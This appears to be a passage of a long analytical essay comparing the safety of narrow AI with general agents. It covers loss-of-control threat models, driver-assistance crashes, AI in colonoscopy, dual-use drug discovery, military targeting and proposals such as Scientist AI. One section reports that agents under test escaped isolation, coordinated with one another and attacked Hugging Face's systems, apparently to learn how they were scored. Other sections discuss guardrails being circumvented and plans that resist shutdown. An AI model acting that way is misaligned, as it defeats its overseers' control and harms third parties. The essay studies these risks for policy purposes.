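One can prefer narrow AI without claiming that it can do everything. Relins and Birks, in a paper not yet peer reviewed, recommend that police forces use a narrow tool wherever one can solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. They argue that building a narrow system forces its developers to do much of the work that safety requires, because the system won't function until they have defined the task, inspected the data and measured the errors.

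When a program judges whether two photographs show the same face, its developers know what a correct answer is, so they can calculate how often the program is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for one ethnic group than another. A general-purpose model's summary of a witness statement has no equally clear standard. Every sentence could be true while the summary leaves out the detail that mattered. An officer could catch the omission only by reading the whole statement, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

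A police force can put the general model to a new use for little more than the cost of writing an instruction, so nothing obliges it to test that use first. The cost of an adaptation in the cost model looks low partly because it leaves out this testing. If proper testing raised it from $1 million to $30 million, the break-even point would rise from 204 tasks to 500. Relins and Birks would say that even this is too generous to the general model, because adequate methods for testing such models in police work don't yet exist. They want forces to pause operational use until those methods are available.

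Their case is strong for decisions that could take away someone's liberty and weaker for routine office work, although they argue that the boundary between the two is hard to draw. A summary that looks like paperwork, for example, may be all a supervisor reads before deciding whether a child is at risk. They also admit that being narrow has not made police technology safe in the past, though it has made the failures easier for outsiders to measure.

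They use the word "narrow" more strictly than most people do. A product that only summarises witness statements still counts as general-purpose AI if it runs on a general-purpose model, because it has the model's faults. A longer process also counts if it uses such a model for just one step. Under that rule, many specialised products now on sale would not count as narrow, and Waymo's driving system probably wouldn't either.

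Relins and Birks expect that forces will often find no usable narrow tool, because the training data don't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. They ask forces to record that finding so that reviewers can see whether the force needed a general model or merely found it convenient.

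## How dangerous narrow systems are when treated as tools

Relins and Birks prefer narrow tools for police work because outsiders can measure how those tools fail, but a tool whose failures can be measured can still be dangerous. Narrowness protects well against a system escaping its operators' control, but much less against accidents, excessive trust, deliberate misuse, or one fault affecting thousands of copies at once.

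### Loss of control

To escape its operators, a system would have to recognise that they might switch it off, find a way to prevent that, and keep running long enough to matter. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that this requires all of goals, intelligence and what they call affordances (the actions open to the system). In their view, removing any one of these would remove most of the risk.

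A Waymo car has a goal and can move two tonnes of metal at speed, but it has only learned how to drive. It has no skill at breaking into computers or talking somebody out of switching it off, and steering and braking give it no way to copy its software to another machine. A system that reads mammograms can do even less, since it only returns a score.

A narrow system can have a goal and still pose little danger. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as having a goal because it prefers winning to losing. They would say the same of an image classifier whose developers had given one kind of answer twice the weight of another. By that standard, a mammogram reader whose developers made it treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm would have a preference of sorts, but it could do almost nothing to act on it. The limits on what narrow systems know and can do are therefore a better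 reason for confidence in them than a lack of goals.

Calling a narrow system a tool does little to show whether it is dangerous. A self-driving car is an agent, yet it is very unlikely to escape. A narrow system for breaking into computers would have much of the knowledge that escape requires, even if its makers called it a tool. Bengio and colleagues therefore give their assurance only on the condition that developers choose a field that doesn't require expertise in skills such as hacking or persuasion.

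They also warn that narrow agents might collude if they were trying to preserve themselves, or that one might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. A program that breaks into computers, one that moves money and one that writes persuasive messages could together do things that none could do alone. They could cooperate without being programmed to if each could reach its goal more easily by working with the others at people's expense. But each would need a goal that extended beyond its task, a way to communicate, and enough understanding to recognise a useful partner. X-ray readers and weather models have none of these, so the warning mainly concerns a future with many capable narrow agents.

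General-purpose agents have already cooperated against their operators' wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

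Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says the agents escaped OpenAI's control. That is fair for several days in July, but the loss of control was not permanent, and activity fell as the agents' runs ended. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. METR relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long records, so its exact counts may be a little off.

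Even so, no image reader or weather model could have done any of this. The agents had to understand software, networks and one another's messages, and the same knowledge makes general-purpose models useful. Defenders of narrow AI are right that it is much less likely to escape control.

### Accidents

A system can cause an accident without having a goal or any intelligence. How bad the accident is depends mostly on what the system controls and how much time people have to step in.

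Two of the worst accidents involving narrow software did not involve machine learning. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program whose only function was to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered the program repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The two pilots on each aircraft were in command and could in principle have overridden the software. But Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew did not know it existed, and both crews had only minutes to work out what was happening.

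A person in charge can prevent an accident only with enough time and information. A radiologist who sees a strange score on a mammogram can look at the X-ray again, and a forecaster who doubts a prediction of a storm tomorrow can check another model. Using software as a tool protects people in these cases, but not in a car that has to brake immediately, which is why Waymo's recalls concerned decisions that nobody could have approved in advance.

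Narrowness limits the kinds of accident a system can cause (one that reads mammograms can't crash a car), but not how many people a single accident can kill.

### Trusting the tool too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions, or to rely on it to notice problems, even when it is wrong. Unlike the other routes to harm, it arises only when a person is supposed to be checking. It tends to get worse as the system improves. A driver who had to correct the car every mile would stay alert, but a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year in a car that needs correcting once in 10,000 miles gets only about one reminder a year to pay attention.

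Tesla's Autopilot, for example, steers within a lane, keeps a set speed and slows for the car ahead, but the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. American regulators opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes, several of them into emergency vehicles at the roadside. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that by 2022 they had found that, where there was video, the emergency crews had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph a car covers about 230 metres in that time, more than twice the 96 metres that Britain's Highway Code gives as the stopping distance from 70 mph. The regulators also had data showing that in 11 crashes the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of those cars gave no warning to pay attention until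 the final minute, and four gave none at all.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing report, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The regulator set about half aside, because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- in 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard;
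- in 111, the driver accidentally switched off the steering and the car left the road;
- in 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet.

At least 13 crashes, which killed 14 people, apparently involved misuse of Tesla's Autopilot that the company could have foreseen. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it too much because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, while its checks on their attention were weak. The regulator called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

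These figures show that a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that a driver is supervising Autopilot. Describing the system as driver assistance made drivers responsible for watching the road, but it didn't ensure that they did. The figures don't show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because they don't include the miles people drove with it on, and some of the same drivers might have crashed without it.

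### Do doctors lose their skills?

People may also remain over-reliant on a system after they stop using it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined this at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who had become used to it performed without it.

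Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients seen without AI afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

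This result is worrying, but it has several other possible explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might simply have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients in the second period were therefore somewhat different. The biggest falls came at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced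 adenomas found per examination didn't change.

A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure that doesn't need a laboratory.

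| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the last row, the less experienced doctors did better while AI was on, and the gain remained after adjustment for differences between patients. Their rate was also higher after AI than before it, but mostly because the doctors who found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. Almost no difference remains after adjustment for which doctor did each examination. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not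 a smaller one. A fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both studies, although they measured different things. The Norwegian design is better because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, but several of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that study's results reassuring.

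Even if the Polish effect is real, AI could still be worth using. Let g be the gain in detection when AI is on, d the loss when doctors who are used to it work without it, and f the share of examinations without it. Detection improves overall if:

(1 − f) × g > f × d

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI increased the share of patients found to have adenomas by 8.1 percentage points. In their own study, that share fell by 6.0 points in examinations without AI after doctors had started using it. If both figures are right, AI improves detection overall as long as fewer than 57% of examinations are done without it. But the researchers suspect that 8.1 is too high, because the doctors in those trials may also have become worse at working without AI. In Poland, even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a slightly smaller share of patients than they had before it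 was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

In a letter about the study, under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths may focus more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, which does no harm unless the software fails or misleads. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. This is sensible, but it uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

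### Misuse

Leaving a person to act on a system's output gives no protection if that person wants to do harm. The danger then depends on what the output makes possible and who can get it. Bengio and colleagues accept that even the non-agentic AI they would like to build could help a user design weapons or propaganda.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed one of its models to propose toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and molecules the researchers had not seen before. The model was narrow and had no goals of its own, and the researchers were surprised by how little they had needed to change.

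The researchers made none of the molecules, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still need a way to make the substance, ingredients that many governments control, a laboratory, and people skilled enough to work there safely. They would then have to produce enough of it and spread it. These steps have usually been harder than knowing what to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and a nerve agent whose formula had been known for decades. Its attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have.

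Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or stretches of DNA, are more worrying because some biological agents can spread by themselves. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that existing tools could help design fairly simple agents such as toxins but could not design a new virus capable of causing a pandemic, partly because the necessary data didn't exist. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design complete, working viruses. Those viruses infect only bacteria, so the result doesn't contradict the National Academies' conclusion, but it suggests that the conclusion may not hold for long.

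The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in its highest category of concern. Most of those 13 were free for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

A user of these tools would still need laboratory skills, materials and a way to test the result, and most of the people who have all three are trying to cure diseases. General-purpose models could make access easier by helping beginners use the specialist tools. The danger would then come from the two kinds of system together, and blaming only the general one would be misleading.

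### Choosing targets for an army

Military software that suggests whom or what to attack is a tool by the usual definition, because an officer has to approve each strike. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian publication, reported that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to armed groups. The magazine's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that the system had marked up to 37,000 people, and that the army had checked a sample and found about 90% of the identifications correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

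Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as "merely tools for analysts". The officers' account is hard to verify, but it is consistent with the military's description, because people can use a system as a tool and still hardly look at the evidence.

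A faster tool also changes the work of the person who approves its output. Suppose ten officers each have eight hours a day for reviews:

- with 50 names a day, they can spend 96 minutes on each;
- with 1,000 names a day, they can spend less than 5 minutes on each.

The officers have the same authority in both cases, but they can examine the evidence properly only in the first. An army could hire more reviewers or approve fewer names, but either would lose some of the speed it bought the system for.

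### When faults coincide

A fleet's average record can hide the serious danger of many cars failing at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars stall independently, about one a day will block a road, and the chance of ten or more stalling on the same day is roughly one in nine million. Now suppose that all 1,000 stall together on one day in 1,000. The average is still one a day, but on the bad day they could block ambulances across the city.

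Waymo's cars had a mild failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark, and the cars stopped at junctions in many parts of the city. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

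A backlog of requests can build quickly. Suppose 40 remote workers each take 30 seconds to handle a request from a car, so together they can handle 80 a minute. If 20 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 120 a minute. After ten minutes it holds 1,200 requests, and the next car will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

The human check, meant to make the cars safer, was part of what stopped them. Requiring approval more often would have made the jam worse. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could decide on their own, which would make them less like tools.

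Small errors can also add up without anyone noticing. Suppose an update to mammogram software lowers its specificity from 98.5% to 98.4%. A clinic that screens 5,000 healthy women a year would go from 75 false alarms to 80, well within normal year-to-year variation. Across a million women, the update would cause 1,000 extra false alarms, but only someone who pooled results from all the clinics could tell. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, commenting to the Science Media Centre on the Polish study, raised the same concern about biased software making mistakes on a massive scale.

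Automatic systems can also trigger one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which rival states give fleets of armed drones fixed rules for when to strike back. One side's response crosses a line that triggers the other's, and leaders who want to stop look weak to their own people. The conflict spreads until it kills almost everyone. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, and by that stage very capable AI is running the fleets. But two rules that each order an attack whenever somebody crosses a border are enough to start the exchange, and such rules are about as narrow as software can be.

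### Lives saved and larger fears

None of these harms shows that people should give up narrow AI. Roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars took over a quarter of the driving and halved the death rate for those miles, they would save about 5,000 lives a year. There is still too little evidence on deaths to confirm such a reduction, but Waymo's record on serious injuries makes it plausible. Banning the cars because they sometimes drive into closed lanes could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

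In medicine the gain is less certain. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, finds that doctors in trials consistently detect more adenomas with AI, but that nobody has followed patients long enough to know whether fewer die of cancer. Doctors using AI also remove 39% more growths of a usually harmless kind, which costs money and worries patients.

The harm that people fear from general AI is of another order. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superhuman AI, possibly including human extinction, above 10%. Even a far lower estimate would dominate the comparison. Suppose, purely for illustration, that narrow systems killed 10,000 people a year worldwide for 50 years, or 500,000 in all. With about 8 billion people alive, a technology that might kill everyone would have the same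 expected number of deaths if the chance were:

500,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.006%, or about 1 in 16,000

Nobody can measure a probability that small for something that has never happened, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood is very hard to establish. They appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which advises great care when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. The calculation won't persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. For anyone who takes the danger seriously, narrow AI is much the safer choice, though its own danger may not be small.

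The comparison also assumes that narrow systems do only limited harm at a time. That assumption is reasonable for cars and X-ray readers but less safe for biological design tools, because a single successful misuse could in principle start a pandemic.

### Are these ordinary risks?

Defenders of narrow AI can reply that societies have long lived with dangerous technologies. Cars, medicines and aircraft all kill people, and regulators test them, investigate failures and order recalls. The harm is usually visible and local, so people can learn from it and try again, but they might not get a second attempt if they lost control of a superhuman system.

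The driver-assistance case supports this reply fairly well. NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot was undermining the driver's supervision, and did not accept that careless drivers alone were to blame. Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings. The regulator treated over-reliance as a defect that the manufacturer had to fix. Aviation authorities likewise grounded the 737 MAX worldwide until Boeing had changed the software.

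Regulators had approved the 737 MAX, and they grounded it only after the second crash. The Autopilot recall came 28 months after the investigation opened, and when NHTSA closed the case it opened another to find out whether the remedy had worked. Software can reach millions of people much faster than that. Regulators also usually examine one product at a time, so they could easily miss the effect of a power cut on a whole fleet or of a small error spread over hundreds of clinics. Better reporting and stress tests of the whole system could deal with much of this without a new kind of law.

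Misuse is harder to handle in this way. A model that designs toxic molecules when asked is not defective, and once people have downloaded it, nobody can recall it. Governments have to rely mostly on controlling the steps after design, for example by restricting dangerous chemicals and having companies that synthesize DNA check their orders. These controls predate AI, but the DNA checks are voluntary in many countries.

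AI that selects military targets falls largely outside ordinary product regulation. Armies must obey the laws of war, but no product regulator can recall their software, and outsiders seldom see the data needed to count its mistakes. The European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on makers of medical and other high-risk systems, doesn't apply to AI used only for military purposes.

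## Proposals to build narrow or non-agentic AI instead

People who think general agents are the larger danger can treat "unnecessary" as advice that society should take the benefits of safer kinds of AI without building general agents. Whether that is good advice depends on what the safer systems can do and on whether the companies able to build general agents would refrain. Proposals for safer systems also differ considerably in what they would restrict.

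### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Their two-part system, called Scientist AI, would contain extensive knowledge of every subject but have no goals.

The first part, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the available data. Each theory is a set of causes and effects, and its weight depends on how well it fits the data and how briefly it can be written down:

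weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length in bits)

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so it has to explain the data much better to catch up.

The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. Suppose two theories explain the evidence on a new drug equally well. One implies a 20% chance of liver damage and the other implies none, so the average is 10%. Ordinary training often leads a system to settle on one theory, and it might then report no risk.

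Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the result, learning partly from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from as many practice games as the rules can generate. They hope the world also follows fairly short laws. When they wrote, researchers had used these methods only on theories within single fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

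The system would keep no memory between questions. Each question would have only one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. Where a forecast could change the outcome, as in an election, users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

Scientists could use such a system to choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second, a positive result would raise the first theory's probability from 50% to 90%. If the chance is 50% under both, the result would not help scientists decide between them. The system would recommend the first experiment, and people would carry it out.

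Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. It would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks one of them, and block the action if the chance was too high. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could get round it. Developers of Scientist AI would therefore have to keep up with the developers of agents.

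### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers might change both the data and the training to avoid accidentally giving goals to the question-answering part.

The data would separate claims from facts. If a company's press release states that a drug is safe, the system would learn that the company made this claim on a certain date, and would separately estimate whether the drug is safe. This should keep the system from simply imitating what people write, including their aims and deceptions.

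Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers. Developers could not favour answers that users liked, or choose the version whose forecasts led to better results in the world. The system could still learn to predict the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answer. Chatbot developers, by contrast, commonly train models on people's ratings, which can teach them to please users.

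The paper includes a proof about the risk that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, the possible predictors can be sorted into groups whose members fit the data about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

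Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users to harm them all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

They offer that figure only as an illustration, and their proof doesn't assume independence. Shared faults are common, though, as Waymo's fleet has shown. A single defect could make a predictor underestimate a whole class of risks and cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in 1,000 had such a defect, R would be at least about one in 1,000. Nobody can calculate R or C for a real system, so the proof sets out conditions for safety without showing that any system meets them. The proof also doesn't cover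 misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

The guardrail in this design withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. This works where silence is the cautious choice, but it may not be in an emergency department, where a doctor has to treat the patient even without an answer.

### Limits on combinations, fields and code

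In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants to prevent only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People could still build systems with one or two of these properties, with stricter rules for those with two. AlphaFold is extremely good at its task but neither general nor autonomous, and a driverless car is autonomous but not general, so he would allow both.

He proposes two main ways to enforce this. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Governments would also cap the computing used to train any model at 10^27 operations, and the computing used to run one at 10^20 operations a second.

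In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, as head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed building superhuman AI for particular problems, such as medicine and clean energy, instead of an unbounded, highly autonomous system. But his medical example, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, runs on a general-purpose model, and he also wanted everyone to have an AI companion, which would have to discuss almost anything. His proposal therefore limits the purposes of Microsoft's products more than the capabilities of the underlying models.

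Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to much less. They divide systems built on AI models into five levels:

1. The model produces an output and has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses which software tool to run and what to put into it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
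5. The model writes new code and runs it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes only the highest of its five levels of autonomy, at which a system can write and run any code, because such a system might override human control. The paper cites as a warning an American false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

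Mitchell and colleagues reached their view by reviewing research, industry surveys and product marketing, then considering how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. This produces a useful list of risks but doesn't measure how often they occur. Their claim that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit is hard to accept, since many programmers find agents that write and run code very useful. They might answer that an agent confined to a sealed environment belongs at level four. That answer depends heavily on the environment staying sealed, and OpenAI's models bypassed the seal on theirs in July 2026.

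### What each proposal gives up

| Proposal | Gives up | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Goals, and nearly all freedom to act | Broad knowledge and high intelligence |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Systems with one or two of the three, below a cap on computing |
| Suleyman | Unlimited scope and high autonomy | Superhuman ability in chosen fields |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Code that a system writes and runs without preset limits | Agents that take many steps within limits |

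These proposals can conflict. A general-purpose agent that could write and run any code would break Mitchell and colleagues' rule, but Aguirre might permit it if it wasn't very intelligent. Bengio and colleagues hope to build a superhuman predictor that answers questions on every subject. It would satisfy Mitchell and colleagues' rule, but it would have the unlimited scope that Suleyman rejects and might exceed Aguirre's cap on computing. Aguirre limits computing to keep people safe, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing because its answers would come closer to the correct probabilities.

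Scientist AI is poor support for the claim that narrow systems are enough. Bengio and colleagues call narrow AI an obvious way to reduce the danger, but they also want the benefits of general AI. They think narrow systems might be enough, for now, for research within a single science. Where a problem needs broader thinking, they suggest training a narrow system to reproduce what a general Scientist AI knows about that field. This would require building the general system first, as Google did with the models that Waymo uses.

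They don't permanently rule out general agents. They would use Scientist AI to study whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely, partly because people might need one to defend against a hostile agent.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program could turn a question-answering system into an agent:

1. Give the system a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and ask which action is most likely to achieve the goal.
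2. Carry out that action.
3. Add the result to the record and return to the first step.

Bengio and colleagues describe such a loop themselves, and accept that asking for plans could bring back the dangerous subgoals they want to avoid. A plan is more likely to succeed if nobody switches the system off halfway through, so an honest predictor might rank plans that prevent shutdown higher.

Their main defence is to have another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer. The limit for each action would have to be very low, because small risks add up. If the guardrail allowed actions with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and an agent took 1,000 of them independently, the chance of at least one harm would be:

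1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk near 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.001%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem in their 2026 paper and suggest a risk budget for the whole series of actions, but leave the details for later work.

Whoever writes the loop can leave out the guardrail, so the guardrail would help a careful company but wouldn't stop a thief who had copied the predictor. To prevent misuse, the owner would have to keep the predictor on its own computers and monitor how people used it, which rules out releasing it for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures will not be enough and that laws and treaties are needed too.

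The Scientist AI proposal has a better answer for agents that people build openly. When developers train an agent by rewarding results, it may acquire goals that nobody chose or can see. In an agent built around an honest predictor, the goal would be in ordinary program code, where an auditor could read it. This would be an improvement, but it makes Scientist AI as much a component of safer agents as an alternative to them.

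### Whether competitors would hold back

If Gwern is right that agents will outperform tools, a company selling only predictors would lose customers. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion in today's money, and they expect military rivalry to add to the pressure to build it.

Bengio and colleagues answer part of this objection in the 2026 paper. A critic might say that a useful system must search for information, run software and learn from the results, and that this requires an agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that ordinary code around the predictor could do the searching and run the software, under rules that people can inspect. The predictor would treat the results as evidence.

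This shows that a system with a non-agentic predictor can act, but not that it would sell as well as its rivals. The design rules out training the predictor on the effects of its own actions, which may be what makes an agent good at long tasks. The paper leaves the design of a full agent for later, so nobody can yet compare such an agent with its rivals.

The other reply is that good alternatives would make an agreement easier. Suppose companies have agreed not to build general agents. Breaking the agreement would bring a company an extra gain g, the chance of detection is d, and the penalty is F. The company has a financial reason to comply if:

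d × F > g

If a treaty banned general agents and violations had a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty needed to deter them would depend on what the permitted systems could earn. If a potential violator would earn $100 billion from general agents and nothing from the permitted systems, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion. If the permitted systems would earn $70 billion, breaking the treaty gains only $30 billion more, and a penalty above $60 billion is enough. Scientist AI could therefore help a treaty work even if it never matched an agent, but someone would still have to negotiate and enforce the treaty.

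The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement covers only superintelligence, so a company could follow it and still build AGI.

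In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed some restraint: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI paused training of its latest models that month because of incidents involving its agents, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

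Pausing development takes more sacrifice than signing a statement, so it is better evidence of commitment. But competition has also weakened commitments to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

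Governments have promised less. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported his position at the time in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). The United States and China agreed to talks on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026).

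None of the 2026 commitments prohibits building general agents. Pacing means building them more slowly and with more supervision. On this record, companies may well pause after something goes wrong, but there is little sign that they would give up general agents.

### Checking that a system is narrow

The chance of detecting a violation of any agreement depends on whether inspectors can tell a permitted system from a forbidden one. This is easy for some narrow systems. For example, inspectors can examine the software around a mammogram reader's network to confirm that the system only returns scores, whatever the network has learned.

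It is much harder when a system takes in and produces text. Suppose a company claims that its language model is useful only for chemistry. Inspectors choose 3,000 tasks from other fields at random, and the model fails them all. By the formula that gave the distance driverless cars need to cover, they can be 95% confident that it could do no more than this share of such tasks:

3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Even 0.1% of the 18,796 tasks in the American catalogue of work is about 19 tasks, and one of them might be dangerous. The test also assumes that the inspectors got the best performance out of the model. A user might succeed where they failed by phrasing the request better or training the model a little further.

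A cap on computing avoids the need to test what a model knows. Very large training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide. But the amount of computing doesn't reveal whether a system is narrow, and a fixed cap becomes less strict as methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. After five years:

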